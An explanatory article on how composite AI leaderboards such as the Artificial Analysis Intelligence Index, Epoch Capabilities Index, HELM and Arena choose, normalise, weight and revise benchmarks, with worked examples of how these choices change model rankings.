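# How composite AI leaderboards combine benchmark scores, and the incentives they create

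## What a composite AI leaderboard is

A composite AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by a single score, which the leaderboard's maker computes from each model's results on several tests. The score is called a composite index, and each test result in it is a component. Most of these leaderboards rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies, university groups and non-profits publish these leaderboards.

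A benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking the answers, so that the results of different models are comparable. Benchmarks vary widely in form, even within one index. Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests models and publishes one of the main indices, uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions for which a language model checks each answer. It also uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks at a computer's command line and an automatic test suite that passes or fails each attempt. One benchmark can supply more than one component of an index. Artificial Analysis takes two from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge: the share of correct answers and the hallucination rate, which is how often a model that does not know the answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining.

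### Why people want one number

AI benchmarks produce more raw results than anyone can read. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses data from a leaderboard that covers 4,416 models and 21,176 questions, or about 93 million right-or-wrong entries. Averaging within each benchmark reduces these to a few scores per model, but the top-scoring model can differ from one benchmark to another, and someone choosing a model has to settle on one. VentureBeat describes the Artificial Analysis rankings as "closely watched by developers and enterprise buyers".

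A composite also stays useful for longer than the individual benchmarks in it. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. If five models score between 97 and 99, for example, their order means little, and a better sixth model can barely score higher. According to the research group Epoch AI, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore requires some way to link scores on old tests to scores on new ones.

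It is less clear what the resulting number means. Truong and Koyejo distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of mercury in a thermometer is only a score, but people accept it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. Benchmarks rarely have a similar theory linking scores to abilities. A model that gets 86% on a test is not necessarily more capable than one that gets 84%. The gap may be noise, a different set of questions might reverse it, and the test may draw on several abilities that do not improve together.

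The makers of the indices differ on what a composite score represents. Artificial Analysis calls its index a "helpful synthesis" and warns that it may not suit every use, but is confident that no other metric is a more useful synthesis. Epoch AI's *FAQ* goes further and likens its index to an IQ test, meant to capture "a broad, underlying capability" (a latent capability, in statistical terms) that helps with many tasks. Epoch adds that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field. Because Epoch's index is meant to estimate an underlying capability, it can be criticised as wrong, not just as unhelpful to a particular reader.

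### From score matrix to ranking

Makers of composite leaderboards follow much the same steps. They choose the components, run the tests or collect results from elsewhere, and arrange the scores in a table, called the score matrix, with one row per model and one column per component. Then they put the columns on a common scale, decide how much each column counts, combine each row into a single number, and publish the ranking.

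Normalisation puts scores on a common scale, and there are several ways to do it. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives a simple example using GPQA, a science test with four possible answers to each question. Random guessing scores 25%, so the method subtracts 25 from the raw score and divides the result by the remaining 75 points. This turns a raw 60% into 46.67% and a raw 25% into zero.

Some components are Elo ratings rather than percentages. Arpad Elo devised this system for chess, and it rates players from head-to-head results. Beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. On the chess scale, a player who is d points ahead wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), ignoring draws. That is 50% for equal ratings, 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400. Elo ratings have no maximum, so they can't be averaged directly with percentages. Artificial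 Analysis therefore converts the ratings from AA-Briefcase, a benchmark in which models produce documents for simulated business projects. It subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 0.5. Epoch avoids the problem by leaving out Elo-style benchmarks.

A component's nominal weight is the share of the index that the index's maker assigns to it. The aggregation rule is the formula that turns the matrix into a ranking. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average over four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general.

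### Three models, two tests

These choices can decide which model ranks first. For example, suppose models A, B and C are scored on two tests with the same nominal weight.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Plain mean | Rescaled mean | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 80 | 58 | 69 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The plain mean adds the two scores and halves the sum. A comes first with 70, B second with 69, and C third with 60.

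The rescaled mean gives the worst model on each test 0, the best 1, and the one in between a proportional score. Scores on test 1 run from 60 to 90, so B's 80 is two thirds of the way up and becomes 0.67. Scores on test 2 run only from 50 to 60, so B's 58 becomes 0.80. B's average is 0.73. A and C each have one best and one worst result, so they both average 0.50. B now wins clearly, and A and C, which were ten points apart, are tied.

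Mean win rate is the share of rival models that a model beats on a test, averaged over the tests. Suppose models A, B and C take two tests. If they rank A, B, C on the first and C, B, A on the second, all three have a mean win rate of 0.50.

Every column is calculated correctly, but the rules differ in how they weigh differences in scores. Under the plain mean, a point counts the same on every test. A leads B by ten points on test 1 and trails by eight on test 2, so A ranks higher. As a result, the test with the widest spread of scores has the most influence on the ranking. The spread is 30 points on test 1 and ten on test 2, so test 1's effective weight, meaning how much it actually moves the ranking, is larger than its nominal half.

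Rescaling removes that advantage by making a point on test 2 worth three on test 1. A's ten-point lead over B on test 1 becomes a third of the scale, and B's eight-point lead over A on test 2 becomes four fifths of it. B does well because the rescaled scores measure strength relative to the other models on each test, and B is never far from the best.

Mean win rate uses only the order of the models on each test and ignores the margins between them. Rescaling a test's scores therefore doesn't affect the ranking, but a trivial lead counts as much as a huge one. If test 2 had 40 problems, C's two-point lead over B would amount to less than one problem, but C would still get full credit for the win.

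The best rule depends on how much a point on each test matters in practice, which the matrix doesn't show. Rescaling discards useful information if A's 30-point lead over C on test 1 reflects a large practical difference. But if the lead is large only because test 1's design spreads scores out, the plain mean gives A too much credit for it.

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every pair of models, counts the pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Test 1 ranks the models A, B, C and test 2 ranks them C, B, A, so the tau between the tests is −1. The tau between the plain mean and the rescaled mean is 0, because both put B above C, they put A and B in opposite orders, and the rescaled mean leaves A and C tied.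 Two rankings can have a high tau and still have different winners. With ten models, swapping only the top two leaves tau at 0.96.

### The main indices

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index currently combines results from nine benchmarks into one score for each model. It covers mainly text tasks in English, and Artificial Analysis reports results for speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. The index is still changing. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 in June 2026, and the current version is 5.0.1.

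The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by Epoch AI, is also current. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. Few benchmarks cover both old and new models, so Epoch fits a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty together with each AI model's capability, rather than averaging scores. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and some of the company's researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product.

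HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is both open-source software for running benchmarks and a family of leaderboards built with it. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani, Lee and colleagues (2022) began with 16 core scenarios, each a task in a particular domain and language, and seven kinds of metric. Accuracy was one of the seven; Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* also lists efficiency, bias and toxicity. They measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of scenario and metric.

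The original HELM ranking used mean win rate, which *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) identifies as a form of Borda count, a voting method that credits a candidate for every rival ranked below it. The later *HELM Arabic* (Mai, 2025) reports a mean score instead. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the HELM software since 1 June 2026 and the leaderboards receive no new evaluations, so they no longer cover the newest models.

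The Open LLM Leaderboard has closed too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly downloadable models, ran it from 2023 and evaluated more than 11,000 of them. From June 2024 the leaderboard used six benchmarks, including GPQA. In March 2025, burtenshaw wrote on the company's site that it was "completed, retired, dead", and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it among archived projects. Its results remain online, so statisticians who study leaderboards still use them.

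The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, launched its AI Dashboard in late 2025. The dashboard has three separate rankings, for text, vision and risk. Each ranks models by their average score on a set of benchmarks: five for text, five for vision and six for risk (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). On the Risk Index, which runs from 0 to 100, a lower score means a safer model. The Center runs the tests itself, so all models are given the same ones.

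A newer composite, the Vals Index, has the narrower aim of reflecting AI's potential effect on the US economy. The testing company Vals AI built it by combining eight benchmarks in finance, coding, law and tax, weighted by each sector's share of US GDP. Six are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions and for outsiders to check the results. In the *Vals Index* (2026), updated on 25 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 70.06%, and the top three models are less than one percentage point apart.

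A composite can hide large differences on individual components. One of the two legal components in the same table is Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which asks for long pieces of legal work. Claude Fable 5.2, the top-ranked model overall, scored 5.0% on it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon, sixth overall, scored 27.1%. Legal services are a small part of GDP, so this difference barely affects the index. Judging by this benchmark, a law firm that bought the top-ranked model for such work would have done better with Gemini 4 Argon.

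### Arena, a ranking by votes

Arena, another well-known ranking, is based on visitors' votes. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. McKay reports in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* that it became LMArena when its founders formed a company. The name was shortened to Arena in January 2026. Visitors enter their own prompts, compare the answers of two models and choose the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings on an Elo-like scale. According to Arena, the mean rating of the top five text models has risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500.

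Arena has no answer key or fixed list of questions, so it has no score matrix like the one described above. It can rate models without pairing each one with every other. One set of Arena data that Truong and Koyejo use has 179 models and votes on 3,779 pairings, fewer than a quarter of those possible. Models that were never paired are compared through the opponents they share. The ratings reflect which answers people prefer, which overlaps with correctness but is not the same, since a voter may like an answer without being able to tell whether it is true.

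Like Arena, the Artificial Analysis index uses head-to-head comparisons, which partly determine its AA-Briefcase ratings. But in AA-Briefcase, every model works on the same 91 tasks and language models act as the judges, and the rating is one of several components in the index.

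## Choosing and replacing the tests

The maker of an index has to choose which tests to include, and revise that choice as models improve. Artificial Analysis publishes a dated history of these decisions, usually with reasons.

### What earns a test a place

Artificial Analysis most often cites saturation as its reason for dropping a test. In June 2026 it removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, from the index, saying it "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently". In September it also removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

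Index makers can also make an existing test harder by cutting its easy questions. CritPt is a set of unpublished, research-level physics problems. When its second version launched, seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 problems on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis (2026) counts only the other 40. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on those 40, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models also solve the 30 excluded problems every time, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, so excluding those problems would widen the gap between them from about six points to 11.

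Stricter marking has a similar effect. GDP.pdf, from Surge AI, poses 100 tasks about long professional documents, with 1,275 marking criteria in total, or about 13 per task. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would pass only about a third of the tasks (0.92^13 ≈ 0.34). The best score in October was 33%, so the leading models may be meeting most of the criteria even though they fail most of the tasks.

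A test hard enough to separate the leading models can be too hard for weaker ones. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets research tasks at a computer's command line, GPT-6 Astra leads with 63%, while most of the open-weights models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) score under 10%, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Epoch AI deals with this by keeping old, easy benchmarks, such as the school maths problems in GSM8K, alongside new ones. This suits an index that estimates each benchmark's difficulty, but in a plain average, an old test would add nearly the same amount to every leading model's score.

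Leaderboards also choose tests for their resemblance to paid work. Artificial Analysis says its index covers "tasks reflecting real-world usage today", and its newer tests resemble jobs more than exams. FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, has 132 tasks that require changes to real open-source projects, and the marking reflects whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. The Vals Index goes further and weights its sectors by their share of GDP. Realistic work is harder to mark because it rarely has a single right answer. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three language models from different companies to judge the documents, partly to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family.

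Artificial Analysis also wants tests with questions or answers that developers cannot see and so cannot train on. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of the index by weight in version 4.1, 40% in 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5.0. Artificial Analysis (2026) says the purpose is "to prevent gaming". As with the Vals Index, outsiders cannot check the full sets, although Artificial Analysis publishes samples of some. Private questions are also not completely hidden, because testing a closed model means sending them to a company that hosts it.

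Cost limits how large a test can be, though in its announcements since June 2026 Artificial Analysis has not named cost as a reason for admitting or dropping one. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task at its highest effort setting, where it reasons most, and $0.98 at its lowest. Tests in which a model works through many steps therefore tend to have few tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70, and passing one more of them adds about 0.21 points to a model's index score. One more correct answer on the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond adds 0.01, so one lucky pass on Terminal-Bench-Science raises the score about 20 times as much.

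### From version 1.0 to version 5.0.1

Versions 1.0 to 1.3 of the Artificial Analysis index ran from January 2024 to 10 February 2025. Version 2.0 lasted until 4 August 2025, after which changes came faster.

| Version | Start | Added or upgraded | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | IFBench, AIME 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 |
| 2.2 | 6 Aug 2025 | AA-LCR (long documents) | none |
| 3.0 | 2 Sept 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | none |
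| 4.0 | Jan 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench |
| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench |
| 4.2 | 4 Sept 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | 7 Sept 2026 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking |
| 5.0 | 27 Oct 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR |

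Version 4.0 removed MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming). VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. The best models had little room left to improve on these tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% on AIME 2025, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, is an investor in Artificial Analysis. On CritPt, one of the replacements, the best score was 11.6%, and several models solved none of its problems.

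Harder tests did not spread out the leaders, though. Aigazine reported that under version 3.0, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each scored 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70. Under version 4.0, the three models scored 51, 48 and 49 respectively. Each score fell by more than 20 points, but the gap between first and third stayed at three points, and Gemini went from joint first to third.

Version 4.1 put more weight on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps instead of answering a question. The Agents category rose from 25% of the index to 34%. It contained GDPval-AA, in which models produce work from 44 occupations, and τ³-Banking, a customer-service test. Terminal-Bench, another agent test, was counted as coding and made up 16% of the index, which brought the total for agent tasks to half.

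Artificial Analysis had held back changes to keep its index stable through several major model launches, but then decided that models were improving too fast to wait for version 5. On 4 September 2026 it released version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated. Version 4.3, released three days later, replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, which tests business workflows across simulated office applications. Artificial Analysis again gave realism, private questions and less saturation as its reasons.

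Saturation does not explain every removal. A blogger writing as datamager had forecast that summer when each test in the index would saturate, meaning that the top models would be expected to score above 90%. In the forecast, GPQA was already saturated, Terminal-Bench 2.1 would saturate in about October, AA-LCR in early 2027, and SciCode (scientific programming) and τ³-Banking after 2028. Artificial Analysis had removed all five by the end of October, so it probably dropped at least SciCode and τ³-Banking for other reasons.

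Version 5.0 kept none of version 4.0's ten tests unchanged. It revised four of them: AA-Omniscience, CritPt, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam (now HLE-Diamond). It dropped the other six and added five new tests, which carry 55% of the weight.

The four remaining benchmarks have also changed a good deal. Artificial Analysis removed the saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, along with the 600 it had published, and added new ones, which brought the total from 6,000 to 3,000. Terminal-Bench has different tasks and different software connecting the model to the computer. In version 5.0.1, from November, Artificial Analysis kept the same suite but regraded every model on CritPt with more robust marking.

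In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, considers creating meaningful tests for the best models harder than raising scores. Raising scores is expensive, he writes, but the method for doing it is much clearer.

### What a revision does to a score

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 28 May that Claude Opus 4.8 had taken first place on its index with 61.4. Anthropic did not change the model afterwards, but its score fell to 56 when version 4.1 of the index arrived on 16 June. By late October, shortly before version 5.0, it was down to 42, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)*.

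Part of the first drop came from a change of scale rather than harder questions. GDPval-AA produces an Elo rating, and for version 4.1 Artificial Analysis reset the scale so that human experts score 1,000. It also changed the judges and gave models more turns. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,890 on the old scale and 1,638 on the new one.

If a new version lowered every model's score by the same amount, readers could easily adjust for it. That was nearly the case in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from about 60 to 55 and stayed about a point behind Claude Opus 4.8. But in October, scores moved in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 when version 4.3 came out to 57 under version 5.0, while GLM-5.3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.AI, fell from 44 to 32.

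The comparison between open and closed models changed just as sharply. The best open-weights model was three points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5.0. Someone comparing charts from before and after the revision on 27 October could have concluded that open models had suddenly fallen further behind. The gap widened when the tests changed, although the new tests may well reveal a weakness that the old ones missed.

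Minor releases can change scores too. Version 4.1.1, released in August, mainly replaced the language models that mark the answers on three tests. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026), more than the gap between first and second place in May.

Artificial Analysis recomputes some old scores, but not all. With version 4.1.1, it moved all its published results to the new method. Version 5.0 required running models on new tests, and far fewer models had scores at first. Sebastian Raschka copies the index scores into his online gallery of language-model designs. Raschka (2026) found that only 15 of the 87 gallery models with a page at Artificial Analysis had a version 5.0 total on 2 November. Some published totals are also estimates, pending a full test. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page from late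 November, has no current index score for that model.

This makes the headline index a poor record of progress. The top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, even though OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. Datamager found these figures and reconstructed four periods of the index using old leaderboards preserved by the Internet Archive. One version change cut the published scores by about 30% on average, and by as much as 50%. Datamager then put the models on a single scale by estimating how hard each test was, so that a low score on a new, hard test would not count as a decline. On that scale, the top score rose from 1,571 to 1,900 over roughly the same year.

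Artificial Analysis adopted a similar solution when it launched the Progress Index alongside version 5.0. The new index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that works much like Epoch's. Artificial Analysis says the index can compare models released years apart. The charts of progress over time in its *AI Trends* now use the Progress Index, while the Intelligence Index still ranks current models.

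Even on a single scale, results depend on which tests are included. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated model quality from benchmark scores and found that the quality-adjusted price of AI services fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for possible contamination (questions that may have leaked into training data) barely changed the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings. But it shifted the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original figure, because it changed the distances between models. Any calculation of the speed of progress depends on those distances.

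### What the index leaves out

Each change to the set of tests also changes which abilities count. The Artificial Analysis index is mainly in English, so being excellent in Swahili or Bangla does not improve a model's position in the main ranking.

Artificial Analysis's index now includes some questions with images, but no video or speech. Artificial Analysis used to run only the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It now uses HLE-Diamond, in which 272 of the 1,000 questions come with an image. A model that cannot read images gets only the text of those questions, but Artificial Analysis still scores it on all 1,000. Getting all 272 wrong would lower the model's overall index score by up to 2.7 points.

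The index no longer tests conversation. In τ²-Bench Telecom, a model had to help a simulated customer fix a phone problem by asking questions and giving instructions. AutomationBench-AA, which has replaced that line of tests, has no customer. AA-Briefcase excludes live interaction, and GDP.pdf allows only one reply. The early 2026 index therefore contained more relevant evidence than the current one for someone choosing a model for a help desk.

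Artificial Analysis also runs tests of health conversations and legal work but reports them outside the index. None of the index's nine current tests checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

### The Benchmark Health Index

All these decisions depend on the index maker's judgement. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a formula instead. It takes the scores that developers published for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, keeps the 158 benchmarks with scores for at least three models, and rates each benchmark on three criteria.

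The first is discrimination, or how well the benchmark separates models. It combines two measures. One is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's score range. The other is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores.

Anti-saturation is the room left at the top. With scores running from 0 to 1, the formula is

0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.2 × (1 − (m + 30k)),

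where w is the average score with stronger models counting for more, m is the plain average and k is the average rise per day. The second half projects the average 30 days ahead, so a benchmark on which scores are climbing fast gets a lower rating.

Impact measures how many capable models have a published score on the benchmark. Zhu, Wang and colleagues add up the capability of those models, divide by the total capability of all 117 models and take the square root. They estimate a model's capability from its win rate on all the other benchmarks, so that a benchmark doesn't influence the estimates used to judge it.

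Each benchmark's final score is 0.326 × discrimination + 0.357 × anti-saturation + 0.316 × impact. The weights come from the data, and a criterion gets more weight if benchmarks vary widely on it and it overlaps little with the other two. The results include several tests used in the Artificial Analysis index over its history.

| Benchmark | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Rank of 158 |
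|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1 |
| LiveCodeBench (version 6) | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 6 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 16 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 20 |
| GDPval-AA | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 43 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 57 |

Artificial Analysis's choices match the formula's rankings for Humanity's Last Exam, but for little else here. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 and added GDPval-AA, which the formula ranks well below both.

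Most of the disagreement comes from different goals. Artificial Analysis wants to separate the newest models, whereas the discrimination measure covers every model with a published score, including weak ones that AIME 2025 can still distinguish from strong ones. The impact score also favours established tests such as AIME 2025, which had published scores for 61 models, compared with only nine for GDPval-AA. Since developers choose which results to publish, a test can earn a high impact score partly because it is useful for marketing.

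To check the formula, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated, such as GSM8K, with five still actively used to test leading models. The first group averaged 0.225 and the second 0.605. This is a modest test, because it shows only that the formula matches common opinion about clear cases.

Adjusting the settings within a criterion, such as the 30-day projection, leaves the ranking stable. Removing a whole criterion changes it much more. Without the anti-saturation criterion, benchmarks move by 16 places on average, and one moves by 82. The ranking therefore still depends on a judgement about which criteria to include, even if the weights are not a matter of judgement.

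The discrimination measure also has a weakness, because its 2% threshold depends on the range of scores rather than on how much a score would vary by chance. HumanEval, an old programming test, had scores for only four models, and every pair counted as clearly different.

The formula also doesn't account for whether questions are private, tasks resemble real work, or the answer key is correct. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first of the 158 benchmarks, but its makers have since cleaned and refined its questions to produce HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis now uses.

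## Scaling and weighting the scores

After choosing the tests, the maker of an index has to decide how much a point on each one is worth. Most use a weighted mean. If a model's normalised scores on k components are x₁ to x_k, its index score is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k,

where the nominal weights, w₁ to w_k, add up to 1. A model that gains ten points on a component with a weight of 0.15 therefore gains 1.5 points on the index. But the x's are normalised scores, and the choice of normalisation can change what a point is worth as much as the weights can.

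### Four ways to normalise

The table shows four common methods applied to two invented tests, both multiple-choice with four options. Five models score 94, 95, 95, 95 and 96 on the first test, which is close to saturated, and 30, 45, 50, 55 and 70 on the second. The last two columns give the distance between the best and worst model after normalisation. Only differences between models affect the ranking, because adding the same amount to every model's score doesn't change their order.

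| Method | Formula for a raw score X | Gap on the saturated test | Gap on the spread-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage | X / 100 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Guessing subtracted | (X − g) / (100 − g), where g is the score from guessing | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Min-max | (X − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 1 | 1 |
| Z-score | (X − mean) / standard deviation | 3.2 | 3.1 |

With raw percentages, the saturated test has almost no effect on the ranking, and subtracting the guessing score changes little. Min-max scaling and z-scores give the two tests about equal influence, so a two-point gap on one counts as much as a 40-point gap on the other. That is risky if the two-point gap is due to chance. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 95% right in the long run will often score 93 or 97.

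If all the models had the same score on a test, the first two methods would add the same constant to each model's total. Min-max scaling and z-scores would require dividing by zero, so the index maker would have to drop the test or set its scores by hand.

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) compares ten models on four data-science competitions. It applies min-max scaling separately to each competition and time limit, then weights the competitions equally. In one competition with a 20-minute limit, the best model's typical error was 0.056190, and many others were within a few ten-thousandths of it. Min-max still gives the best model 1 and the worst 0.

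In another competition, where higher scores are better, the best model scored 0.928 and one weak model scored 0.813. A score of 0.920 would normalise to at least 0.93, because the weak model's score widens the range. If removing the weak models made 0.920 the lowest score, it would normalise to 0.

Unlike min-max scaling, z-scores give the top model more credit when it is far ahead of the others. Suppose nine of ten models score 0 on a very hard test and the tenth scores 50. The leader's z-score is 3, about twice what it would get for coming first on a test with evenly spaced scores. Min-max gives the leader 1 in both cases. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) for people who build indices of countries, notes that extreme values have a greater effect on an index that uses z-scores. An index maker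 can correct for this, for example by leaving out the best and worst component scores.

### Subtracting the score from guessing

Hugging Face adopted the second method for version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave its six benchmarks equal weight. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* acknowledges that the change amounts to reweighting the benchmarks. The formula multiplies every gap between models by 100 / (100 − g). This factor is 2 for questions with two options, 1.33 for four, 1.11 for ten, and 1 for open-ended questions, where guessing earns nothing.

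Adjusting scores for guessing can reverse the order of two models, as the team's example shows. Model A scores 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a test with two options, for an average of 26. Model B scores 10 and 40, for an average of 25. Guessing would earn about 50 on the second test, so the leaderboard rescales that test's scores so that 50 becomes 0 and 100 stays the same. A's 52 becomes 4, and B's 40 becomes 0 because the leaderboard does not allow negative scores. The averages are then 2 for A and 5 for B. This seems fairer, since B has shown some ability on the open-ended test and neither model has shown much on the other.

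The method also makes different kinds of question easier to compare within one benchmark. MuSR, a reasoning test on the leaderboard, has subtests with two, three and five options, and Hugging Face normalises each separately before averaging. Raw scores of 70% on the two-option subtest and 60% on the three-option subtest both become 40.

On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2, the multiplier for a benchmark depends on the number of answer options, not on how well models do. An extra point on GPQA, which has four options, is worth 1.33 points whether a model started at 30% or 90%. In InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024), Alina Lozovskaia, one of the leaderboard's maintainers, said that the method gives more weight to hard benchmarks, on which models score close to random, but this is only loosely true.

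Normalisation can noticeably affect the scores of real models. The instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 70B had a normalised GPQA score of 4.92, against 19.67 for the version without that training. The raw scores were about 29% and 40%. Normalisation widened the gap from 11 points to nearly 15, which raised its effect on the six-benchmark average from 1.8 points to 2.5.

### The current Artificial Analysis weights

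Artificial Analysis mostly uses raw percentages. Within the four equal categories of its index, the components have different weights.

| Category | Component | Weight | What the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Elo rating, converted |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives completed, or zero if the model breaks a guardrail |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Share of attempts that meet every criterion |
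| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Marks for code quality, or zero if a blocking check fails |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Share of attempts that pass every test |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Share of attempts that pass every test |
| | CritPt v2 (40 hardest problems) | 10% | Share of attempts that are correct |
| General | AA-Omniscience accuracy | 10% | Share of answers that are correct |
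| | AA-Omniscience hallucination | 5% | 1 minus the hallucination rate |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Share of answers that are correct |

All the scales have fixed ends, 0 and 100 for the percentages and 500 and 2,500 for the Elo rating. Adding a very weak or very strong model therefore does not rescale the other models' results, as it could under min-max scaling based on the observed extremes. The drawback is that a component's influence depends heavily on how widely its scores spread.

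### From an Elo rating to index points

Artificial Analysis converts AA-Briefcase ratings with the formula

clamp((Elo − 500) / 2,000),

where "clamp" limits the result to between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis fixes the ratings by setting OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, to 1,000. That becomes 0.25, which at a weight of 15% adds 3.75 points to the index. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the top rating in October, 1,812, which becomes 0.656 and adds 9.84 points.

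Within the limits, a lead of 100 Elo points is worth 100 / 2,000 = 0.05 on the converted scale. Multiplying by the 15% weight gives 0.0075, or 0.75 points on an index that runs from 0 to 100. A model could gain the same amount by raising its FrontierCode score by five percentage points, or its GDP.pdf score by 15.

Dividing by 2,000 is therefore a weighting decision too. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, a 100-point lead would be worth 1.5 index points, although the nominal weight would still be 15%. The 500 matters less, because it shifts all the unclamped scores equally. Under the current range, a model would need a rating of 2,500 to earn all 15 points, which on the standard Elo scale means beating Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 98% of the time. Artificial Analysis says it may change the range as models improve.

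Elo ratings can also change after a model's release, as new opponents arrive and the rating method is revised. To keep the index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses for each model when it adds the model to the index. The live AA-Briefcase ratings can then differ from those in the index. If a model's live rating fell by 60 points, its index score would stay the same, though recalculating it would lower it by 0.45 points. Frozen ratings for models added months apart may also be based on different opponents.

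### The judges behind the rating

The AA-Briefcase rating combines whether a model's documents meet a list of pass-or-fail criteria, how good the analysis is, and how professional the documents look. For the last two, a language model compares two submissions for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Artificial Analysis turns the pass-or-fail results into simulated head-to-head matches so that all three measures can feed into one rating. It calculates the ratings with Crowd-BT, a statistical method that allows for unreliable judges when estimating each competitor's strength.

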